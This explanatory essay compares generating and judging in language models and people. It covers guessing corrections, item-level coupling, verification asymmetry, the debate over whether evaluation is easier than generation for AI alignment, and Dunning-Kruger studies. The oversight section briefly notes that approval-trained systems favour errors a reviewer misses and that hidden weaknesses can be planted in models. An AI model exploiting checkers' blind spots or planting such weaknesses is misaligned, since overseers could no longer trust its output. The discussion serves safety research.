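# Generating and judging in people and machines: whether those who produce well also recognise good output

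## What do generating well and judging well mean, and how is the link between them measured?

People show that they know a craft by producing good work and by recognising it. Most people expect anyone who can do the first to be able to do the second. They would find it odd if a fine cook could not tell a good soup from a poor one, but less odd if a food critic cooked badly, as plenty do. The link has long mattered to teachers and test designers, who must decide whether a multiple-choice paper can stand in for a written one. It now matters for computer programs too, since the same program may write an answer and then grade it. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, first circulated in 2023, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued that such programs produce more than they understand. They used "understanding" to cover both picking the right answer from a set and answering questions about an output.

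Generation means producing an answer or a performance from the task alone, as when a cook makes fish soup to order. Discrimination means picking the good answer out of several candidates, as when a critic tastes four soups and names the best, or a student ticks one box of four. Verification means deciding whether a single candidate is correct or good, without a reference answer. Judging is the general term for discrimination, verification and grading.

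Performance on discrimination and verification can differ because a set of candidates provides information that a single answer does not. A student who has forgotten a date may still see that three of four options are impossible. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) chose verification for their experiments partly because a judge that compares answers has to solve something like a multiple-choice question, and its skill at that may obscure its skill at judging.

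The difficulty of a discrimination test depends on which wrong candidates it includes, as well as how many. A hard negative is a wrong candidate that differs only subtly from the right one, while an easy negative is plainly off topic. If the question is the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is a fairly hard negative and "a bicycle" is an easy one. An adversarial input is an input that someone has chosen or altered to cause errors in the system under test, and a hard negative can serve as one. Because the test designer sets the difficulty by deciding which wrong candidates to include, nobody can state how difficult discrimination is in general.

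To score generation, someone or something has to judge the output. An answer key is enough for arithmetic, but a story or a soup needs a rater. Researchers increasingly use a model judge, a language model that grades or compares outputs, for this. If the grader makes mistakes, a good generator can get a low score.

### How a language model generates and judges

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44 and "the" with 0.33. To generate text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position. Once "all" has been added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The program answers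 a question in the same way, by generating a continuation of the question's text.

Researchers can get a judgement from a language model by asking it whether a sentence is good English, in which case the reply is itself generated text. They can also skip the question and read the probabilities the model assigns to words. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, give the example "The keys to the cabinet". A model that has learned English subject-verb agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word.

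Reading a model's probabilities and asking it a question can give different answers. Hu and Levy tried both methods on six models, including GPT-3 and two versions of GPT-3.5, with tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar. The probabilities generally showed at least as much knowledge as the replies, and the two differed more as the question looked less like next-word prediction. Hu and Levy suggest that this may require distinguishing performance, what a system does on a given test, from competence, what it is able to do under suitable conditions. Answering a question about a sentence requires more than knowing the grammar, and *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reports that extra demands of this kind hide what smaller models can do. A poor judgement in reply to a question is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

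For candidates longer than one word, the usual method is to add up the logarithms of the token probabilities and choose the candidate with the highest total. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) scores its forced choices this way and keeps all candidates to the same number of tokens. When lengths differ, the method favours shorter answers. For example, a three-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6 has an overall probability of about 0.22, so it loses to a single-token answer with a probability of 0.3.

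Inferring a model's judgement from the probabilities it assigns to answers also builds in a link between generating and judging. If a model always wrote its most probable answer and that answer was right, the same answer would be more probable than any three alternatives. The model would then almost certainly choose it, provided the question and wording stayed the same. If the model is instead asked for its judgement, it can write the right answer and then choose a wrong one. Whether a study finds such cases therefore depends partly on how it collected its judgements.

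### Two meanings of "asymmetry"

Writers often report an "asymmetry" between generating and judging, but they use the word for two different claims. The first is about the level gap, which is average success at judging minus average success at generating on the same tasks. If a class scores 70% on a multiple-choice paper and 60% when it has to write out the answers, the level gap is 10 points in favour of judging. The second is about coupling, which is how well success at generating predicts success at judging.

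We can't infer the coupling from the level gap, or the level gap from the coupling. Every pupil could score 10 points higher on a multiple-choice paper than on a written one while the class ranking stayed the same, giving a clear level gap with perfect coupling. Or the two averages could be equal while the pupils who wrote well were no better than the rest at choosing the right answer.

The level gap between recognising and producing correct answers matters to anyone who substitutes multiple choice for a written test. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests whether language models can give historically plausible responses, avoids multiple choice on the grounds that it works as a substitute only if recognising a correct answer is roughly as hard as producing one. To check this, the paper had each model choose between the true answer and one of its own answers that had scored below 0.5. All the reasoning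 models (models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering) could reject their own wrong answers. A multiple-choice version built from those answers would have made these models look better at the original task than they were.

### Correcting for guessing

Raw percentages cannot show a level gap, because a judge can be right by luck. Blind guessing scores 25% with four options and 50% with two, but close to nothing on an open question. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, notes that a score of 0.5 is evidence of ability when chance is one quarter but not when chance is one half.

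The standard correction, for a proportion p of right answers on questions with k options, is

(p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

The correction gives 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score. For a score of 60% on four-option questions, it gives (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 47%. On a 100-question test, a student with this score would get 40 wrong. Blind guesses among four options are wrong about three times for every time they are right, so 40 wrong answers suggest about 13 lucky guesses. Subtracting these from the 60 right answers leaves 47. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, writes the same correction as R − W/(k − 1), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers and k is the number of options.

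Correcting for chance can reverse a finding. A model that writes the right answer 50% of the time and picks it from four options 60% of the time seems to be 10 points better at judging. After correction, it is about 3 points worse. Scores on yes-or-no verification fall further, from 60% to 20% when half the candidates are correct. When nine in ten candidates are correct, a judge that approves everything scores 90%, so the formula with k = 2, which sets chance at 50%, no longer applies.

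Even where the correction for guessing applies, it does not fully remove the effect of guessing. It assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly. Frary gives the example of a student who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one option on each. Guessing among the other three yields 5 right and 10 wrong on average, for a corrected score of 1⅔, although the student's "knowledge of the answer" is zero. Frary adds that people can recognise answers they cannot produce, and that no theory predicts how often. A corrected multiple-choice score therefore does not estimate what the same person would score by writing the answers, and measuring that requires an experiment with both formats.

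The correction does not change the coupling across people if everyone answers every question and all questions have the same number of options. In that case, it stretches and shifts everyone's raw score by the same amounts, so rankings and correlations stay the same.

### Measuring coupling item by item

The most direct way to study coupling in a single person or model is to use the same items for both tasks and ask whether the successes fall on the same items. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, do this with a conditional difference:

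P(generated right | judged right) − P(generated right | judged wrong).

The vertical bar means "given that". A large positive difference means that success at judging an item predicts success at generating it. Zero means that the two are unrelated, and a negative value means that the system is more likely to generate an item correctly when it judges that item incorrectly.

Two invented systems show how much the averages leave out. Each generates 60 of 100 items correctly and judges 70 correctly.

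| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 45 | 58 |
| Only the judgement right | 25 | 12 |
| Only the generation right | 15 | 2 |
| Wrong on both | 15 | 28 |
| Generated right, given judged right | 45/70 = 64% | 58/70 = 83% |
| Generated right, given judged wrong | 15/30 = 50% | 2/30 = 7% |
| Conditional difference | 14 points | 76 points |

The two systems would look identical on a benchmark that reported only averages. But when System B misjudges an item, there is a 93% chance that it also failed to generate the answer, compared with 50% for System A. If the two skills were unrelated, a system would get 42 items right on both (60% of 70), and System A gets barely more than that.

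With these averages, the overlap also cannot exceed 60 items, so the difference cannot exceed 86 points. If the judging test had four options, a system that knew 60 answers and guessed blindly at the other 40 would reach that limit. It would get 10 of those 40 right by luck, and so score exactly 60 on generating and 70 on judging. Its level gap would come entirely from guessing, and the correction would remove it.

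The level gap and the coupling also diverge in real models. Sieker and Zarrieß tested 14 language models on tasks that depend on what a sentence takes for granted. One task used phrases like "a sun", where listeners expect "the sun". Mistral-7B, a small open model, was 36 points more accurate at judging these sentences than at completing them. Its conditional difference was −30 points, meaning it completed sentences less accurately when it had judged them correctly than when it had misjudged them. The completion task offered a choice of two words, so it was itself close to a discrimination task. On one set of questions with false assumptions, such as "How old is the current king of France?", GPT-4o was about equally accurate in both roles, and its conditional difference was 94 points.

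The measure fails when scores are at the extremes. GPT-5 completed all the "a sun" items correctly, so its conditional difference was zero regardless of its judgements. That zero is not evidence that generating and judging are separate skills. If a model judges every item correctly, there are no misjudged items from which to calculate the second probability, so the difference is undefined.

### Coupling across persons, models and tasks

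The link can be measured across people, models and tasks as well as across items. Across people, the question is whether better cooks are better tasters. Across models, it is whether the systems that write the best answers also grade best. Across tasks, it is whether a cook judges soup better than bread because he cooks soup well.

The link between generating and judging across models can differ from the link across items within a single model. Suppose three models generate 30%, 60% and 90% of items correctly and judge 40%, 70% and 95% correctly. The two skills are almost perfectly correlated across these models. Within each model, though, success at generating an item might be unrelated to success at judging it, because a larger model can be better at everything without its two skills having much to do with each other. The reverse can also happen. In a class of equally able pupils, there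 are no differences between pupils to correlate, but each pupil may get the hard questions wrong both when generating answers and when judging them.

Lin and colleagues found the first pattern in 11 models. Across models, the better generators were generally the better judges. To look at single items they had to deal with a nuisance: all 11 models called answers correct more often than the answers were, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. On an easy question the answer under judgement is usually right, so a lenient judge passes it and scores a hit, and the same judge also finds the question easy to answer. Generation and judging then look linked merely because some questions are easy. Their remedy was a partial correlation, which removes the part of the association that runs through the correctness of the judged answer:

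r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)].

Here G records whether the judge answers the question correctly itself, J whether it judges the other model's answer correctly, and A whether that answer was in fact right. Each r is an ordinary correlation. Before any such adjustment, r(G,J) would be about 0.13 for System A and 0.71 for System B. Of the 33 partial correlations that Lin and colleagues computed for three datasets, 25 fell below 0.3 and none exceeded 0.5. Across the set of models, better generators tended to be better judges, but whether a model answered a particular question correctly was a poor guide to whether it judged another model's answer to that question correctly.

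Self-consistency is easy to confuse with coupling. To measure it, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ask a model to produce something with a certain property, such as a multiple-choice question whose answer is "none of the above". They then ask the same model whether its product has the property, or to solve the question. They count how often the two responses agree, correcting for chance, and need no answer key. But a model that writes a false example of a concept and then approves it counts as consistent, even though it was wrong both times. Among the ten models they tested, the more self-consistent ones also repeated more of the physician-confirmed errors in a medical dataset.

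## When is judging an answer easier than producing one?

How hard it is to judge an answer compared with producing one depends partly on the task, whoever attempts it. Some answers take years to find but only a moment to check, while others are easy to produce and very hard to check.

Factoring a large number is much harder than checking the factors. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can multiply a proposed pair and compare the result in a split second. Internet security depends on this difference. The difference is smaller for Sudoku. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a solver has to try many candidates against the rules, but checking a completed grid is trivial.

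Computer scientists call one class of problems like these NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, a completed grid proves that the answer to "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" is yes. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve that quickly without any evidence.

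Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem quickly doesn't need the evidence. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same. If they were, every problem with quickly checkable evidence would also have a quick solution. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ. A proof of this would show that for some problems in NP no method is quick in every case, but not that factoring is one of them or that typical cases are hard.

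Problems in NP are also guaranteed to have short, easily checked proofs only when the answer is "yes". A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows a general way to give a similarly short proof that a large Sudoku has none. Likewise, it can be much easier to show that a piece of work has a fault than to confirm that it has none.

### How a checker improves a weak generator

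A reliable checker that is easy to run can turn a poor generator into a good one. Suppose a program gets a problem right on 10% of tries. If it makes 20 independent tries and a perfect checker picks out any right answer, the pair fails only when all 20 tries are wrong, so it succeeds 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, of the time. Choosing one of the 20 answers at random would succeed only 10% of the time.

This assumes that every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened on the others. A program that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine would also average 10%, but it would solve no more problems with 20 tries at each than with one.

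Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers from the first program, 100 are right and 900 are wrong:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Rejected | 10 | 720 | 730 |

The checker is right about 810 of the 1,000 answers, so it is 81% accurate. But only 90 of the 270 answers it accepts are right, because wrong answers are so common that the fifth of them it accepts outnumber all the right ones. If the program keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, that answer is right about 33% of the time, and allowing more tries doesn't raise this figure. With a perfect checker, the program would have an 88% chance of getting a right answer within 20 tries.

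Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. A checker that rejected 55% of right answers but never accepted a wrong one could still reach 88% with 46 tries instead of 20. The checker in the table accepts 20% of wrong answers, and would have to accept only about 1% for nine in ten of its accepted answers to be right.

Adding checkers helps if they make different mistakes. If three such checkers erred independently, 91% of the answers that all three accepted would be right. If all three made the same mistakes, they would do no better than one.

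### How a generator can serve as a judge

Someone who can solve a problem can check another person's answer by solving the problem and comparing. Suppose a student can solve 60% of a set of problems, each with a single right answer. She marks a pile of answers, half of which are right, on easy and hard problems alike. When her own solution is right, she marks the answer correctly. When it is wrong, she rejects the answer unless it contains the same mistake, and rejection is correct about half the time. She therefore marks about 80% of the answers correctly, which is about 60% after correction for guessing, so she marks as well as she solves.

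This method takes as much work as generating an answer. It also fails when there are many good answers, since two excellent fish soups can taste different. And it misses any mistake the marker shares with the author, which is a particular risk when a model marks its own work.

With a language model, a method that takes less computation is to count an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that judges badly by this method must also generate badly.

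They divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The model's generation error, err, is the total probability that it gives to E. In the judging test, half the items come from the distribution of text on which the model trained, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model counts as accepting an item if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of items that the model misjudges (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then

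err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's outputs have a probability above the threshold and how often the training text does.

The theorem assumes error-free training text. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to make models err more. The bound is useful only if the two subtracted terms are small, which requires a well-calibrated model and far more possible errors than valid outputs. Birthday questions meet the second requirement. Each has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to errors is about 0.5%. If a model misjudged 20% of such items and δ were 2%, it would have to generate errors at least 37% of the time.

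The proof looks separately at the two ways of misjudging an item:

- **Accepting errors.** If the model accepts a fifth of all possible errors, it gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|. Together they take up more than a fifth of its probability, so it generates them more than a fifth of the time.
- **Rejecting valid text.** If 30% of the training text falls below the threshold, a calibrated model also produces outputs below the threshold about 30% of the time. Valid outputs can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are few of them and each has a low probability. The rest must be errors.

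Adding the two amounts gives the bound. The factor of 2 appears because valid items and errors each make up half of the test.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to match a large body of text. If δ were large, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor would improve the match. Later training is for other purposes and can make the model less well calibrated. A model can avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then match the training text so badly that δ would be large and the bound would be uninformative.

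The theorem does not guarantee that a good judge generates well. Suppose a model puts half its probability on ten of a million possible errors. It generates an error half the time, but a test that picks errors at random will almost never include those ten. The model could pass the test easily and still fail on hard negatives such as those ten.

The theorem is also about the model's probabilities, not its replies when asked whether an answer is valid. Hu and Levy found that the two can differ. The theorem allows that a model's probabilities could separate valid outputs from errors perfectly while its replies were no better than chance, so experiments are needed to find out how well models judge when asked.

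### When producing is easier than judging

Kalai and colleagues say their result shows that generating valid outputs is harder than classifying them. The result applies to a model that has to match the whole range of its training text. A generator that can choose what to produce may have a much easier task.

Anyone with a computer can produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. Judging whether someone else's 2,000-digit number has exactly two prime factors is much harder, because nobody knows a fast way to do it without factoring the number. The producer's only advantage is that she knows the factors, so checking becomes easy if she supplies them with the number.

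Computer programs are a more extreme example. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

*The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) describes a similar difference in formal grammars, which are sets of rules that define the sentences of a language. A program can generate a sentence by applying the rules at random until nothing is left to expand, in time proportional to the number of steps. Parsing a sentence means deciding whether the rules allow it and working out its structure. For context-free grammars, a widely used type, a standard parsing method takes time proportional to the cube of the sentence's length. For the most powerful grammars, no method can always decide whether the rules allow a given sentence.

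Peyrichou nevertheless rejects the summary that generation is easy and parsing is hard. Randomly generated sentences are grammatical but useless. Speakers usually have something particular to say, and generating a sentence under constraints like that can be as hard as parsing one, or harder. On this account, the two tasks differ because a parser is always constrained by its input, while a generator may or may not be constrained. The speaker also knows what she meant, which the listener has to infer.

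The paper is a survey with no experiments, and some of its evidence that generation can be hard is indirect. Peyrichou cites, for example, work that treats turning a meaning into text as a version of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. This shows that a method for solving such problems could also generate the text, but not that generating text is as hard as the worst of those problems. Sudoku illustrates the argument better. Filling a grid with random digits is easy, and the difficulty comes entirely from having to obey the rules and keep the printed digits.

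### The dispute over a general rule

Whether checking is generally easier than producing matters to people who want to hand work to AI systems and check the results. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022), then at OpenAI, proposed doing this for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Leike based the plan partly on the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Paul Christiano (2022), another alignment researcher, made a stronger claim about research and development in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, writing that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

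Leike supports the principle that judging is easier than producing with examples from many fields. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Football fans can tell who is winning, though few could play at that level. Shoppers can compare phones that they could not build, and employers spend far less time assessing work than employees spend doing it.

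These examples are not a fair sample of all tasks. NP contains only problems with evidence that is quick to check, so it cannot show that most problems are like that. Leike argues that a sport is worth watching only if the audience can tell who is ahead, so people have selected popular sports partly for being easy to judge. He also gives nutritional supplements as an example of a product that buyers judge badly. Testing one takes expensive laboratory equipment, and low-quality supplements often flood the market.

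Leike's evidence from academic research is more direct. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is clearly better than chance, but perhaps by less than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also does not prove that the committees are right.

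John Wentworth, a critic of the principle, thinks people often fail to notice when work is bad. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he uses the goods in his own house as examples. He expects that if he researched any one of them in depth, he would usually find faults that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix these faults because buyers don't know to look for them.

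One commenter on the post replied that Wentworth was attacking the claim that verification is *easy*, when the principle is only that it is *easier* than generation. On that reading, a fridge with hidden faults is a counterexample only if designing a better fridge would take less effort than finding the faults. This seems right as a defence of the principle, but it doesn't show that delegation is safe. Wentworth answered that if survival depends on an AI system having a property that people can't verify, they can't safely delegate the work, even though other properties may be easy to check.

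Defenders of the principle can also reply that a client who wants a program that stops doesn't need a method that works for every program. She can reject any program that does not obviously stop, or ask the programmer for a proof, just as a judge can ask for the prime factors of a number. This works as long as she knows when she hasn't understood something. A commenter on Wentworth's post says that a reviewer can send back work he cannot follow, but that the risky cases are those where he feels sure and has overlooked something.

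### When checking loses its advantage

Checking has no advantage if it means doing the work again. Cook suggests that people tend to expect checking and producing to take similar effort because they imagine the checker retracing every step. Checking the sum of a column of figures does roughly require that. But checking two proposed factors by multiplying them is quick because it avoids the search that produced them. Wentworth points out that a software buyer could in principle use formal tools to prove that a contractor's code does what she wants, but describing what she wants precisely enough for the tools can take as much work as writing the code.

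Long outputs are hard to judge because a fault could be anywhere. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike accepts that people could not reliably evaluate an entire codebase written by a language model. He suggests having a second model point out possible bugs, since confirming a bug is much easier than finding it. This should help, but confirming one bug does not show that there are no others. If a reviewer catches each fault 90% of the time, independently of the rest, she will catch all 20 faults in a 20-fault output only 12% of the time. Even an outright failure may not show where the fault is. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if 100 people all do their parts correctly. If it fails, each of them may be unable to tell whether their own part was to blame.

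Subtle faults are especially hard to catch when someone has deliberately hidden them. Leike makes an exception to his principle for such adversarial inputs, although he thinks even these might be easier to evaluate than to generate. He notes that someone can plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the randomness in its training, and an evaluator who doesn't know this trick will miss it. Running code is often the easiest way to test it, but a reviewer can't safely run code they suspect is malicious. Leike suggests that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

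A generator can also exploit a checker's mistakes without anyone intending it to. Discussing an earlier post by Leike online, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), one commenter objected that selecting research proposals because they impress a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. Another illustrated the problem with invented numbers. If 2^200 possible proposals look promising and only 2^100 of them are correct, a promising proposal picked at random is almost certainly wrong. The problem is the same as with the imperfect checker described earlier, but a far larger share of the answers are wrong.

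The calculation depends on picking proposals at random, but researchers don't work that way. As someone replied in the same discussion, the argument would apply just as well to proposals by people. The important question is how the generator arrives at its output. Someone trying to solve the problem will make some honest mistakes, and a reviewer may catch many of them, but training a system to win approval favours the very mistakes that the reviewer misses. Leike himself doubted in that discussion that people could reliably avoid accepting bad alignment proposals without help from AI.

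Some tasks have no agreed standard to check against. Wentworth's example is choosing the fridge that best serves his own long-term values. He cannot write down a test for this, and he could not tell whether a supposed proof had described his values correctly. A commenter replied that nobody has defined this problem precisely enough for a computer to work on, so it is not a hard problem in the sense of P and NP. More computing power would not help, because the buyer would first have to work out what she wants from a fridge. She would need to know that both to design a good one and to recognise one.

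## Do people who perform well also judge performance well?

The best-known argument that people who do something well also judge it well comes from Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They claimed that the skills that make someone competent are often "the very same skills necessary to evaluate competence", in themselves or in anyone else. In their example, a person who doesn't know the rules of grammar can't reliably write a correct sentence or spot an incorrect one.

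"Unskilled and Unaware of It" (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reports four studies of Cornell University undergraduates, one on humour, one on grammar and two on logic. The paper is famous for graphs in which the weakest students rate themselves far too highly. But how people rate themselves depends on vanity and on guesses about their classmates, as well as on the ability to recognise good work. Only one part of one study compared how well strong and weak students judged other people's answers.

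### Marking other students' tests

In the grammar study, 84 students took a 20-question test. Each question showed a sentence with part of it underlined, and the student either left that part alone or chose one of four rewordings. Four to six weeks later, Kruger and Dunning invited back the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter, and all came. Each student received five classmates' tests and estimated how many questions each classmate had got right. The scores on the five tests had the same average and spread as those of the whole class, and the students knew this. Afterwards the students looked at their own tests again and rated themselves a second time.

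| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Own score out of 20 | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| Average correlation between marks given and true scores | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Total error over five tests, in questions | 17.4 | 9.2 |
| Guess at own percentile before marking | 61 | 70 |
| Guess at own percentile after marking | 65 | 80 |
| True percentile | 10 | 89 |

The weak students misjudged scores by about 3.5 questions per test and the strong students by about 1.8. The test statistics imply differences between the groups of 0.7 standard deviations for the correlations and 0.8 for the errors. These are large effects, but with only 36 people, the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to well over one standard deviation. The comparison also leaves out the middle half of the class, so it exaggerates the difference between two students picked at random. The weak students still had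 some ability to judge quality, since the marks they gave rose with the true scores.

Strong students raised their self-ratings after marking their classmates' tests. They had apparently assumed that their classmates did about as well as they did, and saw from the marking that this was wrong. The weak students saw many tests that were better than their own but did not lower their self-ratings.

The experiment is weaker evidence about generation than its usual description suggests, because the grammar test was itself a discrimination test in which nobody had to write a sentence. To mark a classmate's multiple-choice test without an answer key, a student more or less has to take the test again and compare answers. Students who chose badly the first time are unlikely to do this well. The result shows that people who choose the right wording also recognise when others have chosen it, though they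 might still write clumsy sentences themselves.

The two groups may also have differed in effort. Students took the first test for extra course credit, and some of the low scorers may have rushed. If they rushed the marking too, carelessness would explain part of the link.

### The self-rating graphs and their critics

Kruger and Dunning's results on self-ratings are much better known. In their first logic study, 45 students took a 20-question test and guessed how their scores ranked. The 11 students in the bottom quarter averaged the 12th percentile but guessed the 62nd, while the top quarter averaged the 86th and guessed the 68th. Kruger and Dunning concluded that weak students lack the skill to see their own mistakes.

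Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern even without such a deficit. When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be closer to average on the other, so the students with the lowest scores tend to make guesses that are less extreme than their scores. They also have almost no room to guess too low.

Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and replied that regression should make the top and bottom quarters equally wrong, whereas the bottom quarter was much further out. In 2002, Krueger and Mueller combined regression with the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to think they are above average. Together, the two can explain the lopsided errors. Suppose every student guesses the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, are then too high by more than 50 points, and the top quarter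 are too low by about 22. This is close to the pattern in the logic study, even though no student in the example has more insight than any other. The real students were not far from this, as their self-ratings had correlations of only 0.05 to 0.19 with their scores.

According to a 2023 article in Fortune, asking students to rank themselves against others, rather than just guess their scores, also greatly exaggerates the errors of the lowest scorers. The bottom quarter in the logic study overestimated their scores as well as their rank, guessing 14.2 right when they had 9.6. But the top quarter guessed almost the same number, 14.0, when they had 16.9.

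An article in The Psychologist replies to Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala, who call another part of the problem "double-dipping". Researchers use the same test to sort people into strong and weak groups and to measure how wrong their self-ratings are. An unlucky low score therefore both puts a student in the weak group and makes them look overconfident.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed two tests that avoid comparing quarters and applied them to the measured and self-rated intelligence of 929 people. The first checks whether less able people's self-ratings scatter more widely around the overall trend, as they should if those people judge themselves less accurately. The second checks whether the trend is curved rather than straight. They found that people misjudged their intelligence to the same degree across the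 whole range of intelligence.

Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, disputes this because they converted self-ratings to IQ points by treating equal steps on the rating scale as equal steps in IQ, when a bell-shaped scale was probably more appropriate. The choice matters most at the extremes. On a bell-shaped scale, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile adds about 4 IQ points, while moving from the 89th to the 99th adds more than 16. The conversion can therefore affect whether an analysis finds a curved relationship.

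None of these objections explains away the result of the marking experiment, because it measured how accurately students marked other people's tests. Bad luck on the first test would have put some capable students in the bottom group, making the two groups more alike as markers.

### A model of how people estimate their own scores

Even if regression and vanity produce much of the graph, weak performers might still be worse at recognising their own mistakes. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) built a mathematical model to separate the two explanations. The model assumes that people reason sensibly from poor information. A student who leaves an exam unsure how it went will guess a score near what she expected beforehand. However good her insight, that guess will be too high if she did badly and too low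 if she did well.

The model starts from a standard formula for the probability that a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. People do not know for certain which answers they got right, so the model includes an error rate, ε, for these beliefs. The probability that a person *thinks* an answer is right is then

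(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P).

The first term covers right answers that the person recognises as right, and the second covers wrong answers that the person takes for right. With ε at 0.4, a student who gets 80% of questions right believes she got 56% right, and one who gets 30% right believes he got 46%. A 50-point difference in performance becomes a 10-point difference in perceived performance. With ε at 0.5, their impressions contain no information about how well they did. The full model also allows for lucky guesses. Each person estimates their score by combining these impressions with a prior belief about their own ability.

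Jansen and colleagues compared two versions of a model of how people estimate their own scores. In one, everyone is equally likely to misjudge whether their answers are right. In the other, people with higher scores make fewer of these errors, as Kruger and Dunning's explanation requires. The predictions differ mainly for very low and very high scorers, so a test needs many participants. About 3,500 people recruited online took a grammar test and about 3,500 took a logic test, with questions as close as possible to those Kruger and Dunning used in 1999. They then estimated how many of the 20 questions they had got right.

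The second version fitted better in both studies, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. In the grammar study, its best-fitting error rate fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. In the logic study, it fell from 0.50 to 0.35. So weak performers seemed to get less information from their own work.

However, letting the error rate vary reduced the model's squared error by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic, an improvement that a statistical test can easily detect with thousands of participants. The version of the model with no special deficit already reproduced most of the pattern. Based on the fitted values, even the best scorers seem to have misjudged about a third of their own answers.

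These error rates are indirect estimates, because Jansen and colleagues analysed only people's guesses at their total scores, not their beliefs about particular answers. They note that changing how firmly people hold their prior beliefs gives similar patterns, so their conclusion is about how much people revise their opinion of themselves in response to their performance. A weak student might notice as many mistakes as a strong one but be slower to lower his opinion of himself. The study also provides no direct evidence about how well people judge others' work.

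The Dunning–Kruger effect may not appear in every field. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* looked for it in creative work and found no strong support for it.

### Does teaching the skill improve judgement?

A correlation between doing and judging cannot show that one causes the other, so in their last study Kruger and Dunning tried to make people more competent to see whether their judgement also improved. They gave 140 students ten logic puzzles. Each puzzle showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, for example that every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the back. The student had to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. Many people also turn over the 7, but nothing on its other side could break the rule.

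A random half of the students then read a short training packet on this kind of reasoning, while the rest did an unrelated task for about ten minutes. Afterwards, all the students marked each answer on their own tests as right or wrong.

Trained students marked 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, against 6.3 for untrained students. The difference was larger in the bottom quarter, who had solved only 0.3 puzzles on average and marked 9.3 answers correctly with training but 3.5 without it. The trained students in this quarter thought they had solved about five puzzles before the training and one after it.

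General suspicion of their own answers does not explain how students marked their work after the training. It could explain the weak students' results alone, because nearly all of their answers were wrong and marking everything wrong would have been almost perfectly accurate. But the top quarter had solved every puzzle, and after the same training they marked an average of 9.9 of their ten answers correctly. If the training had only made students suspicious, these students would have rejected more of their correct answers.

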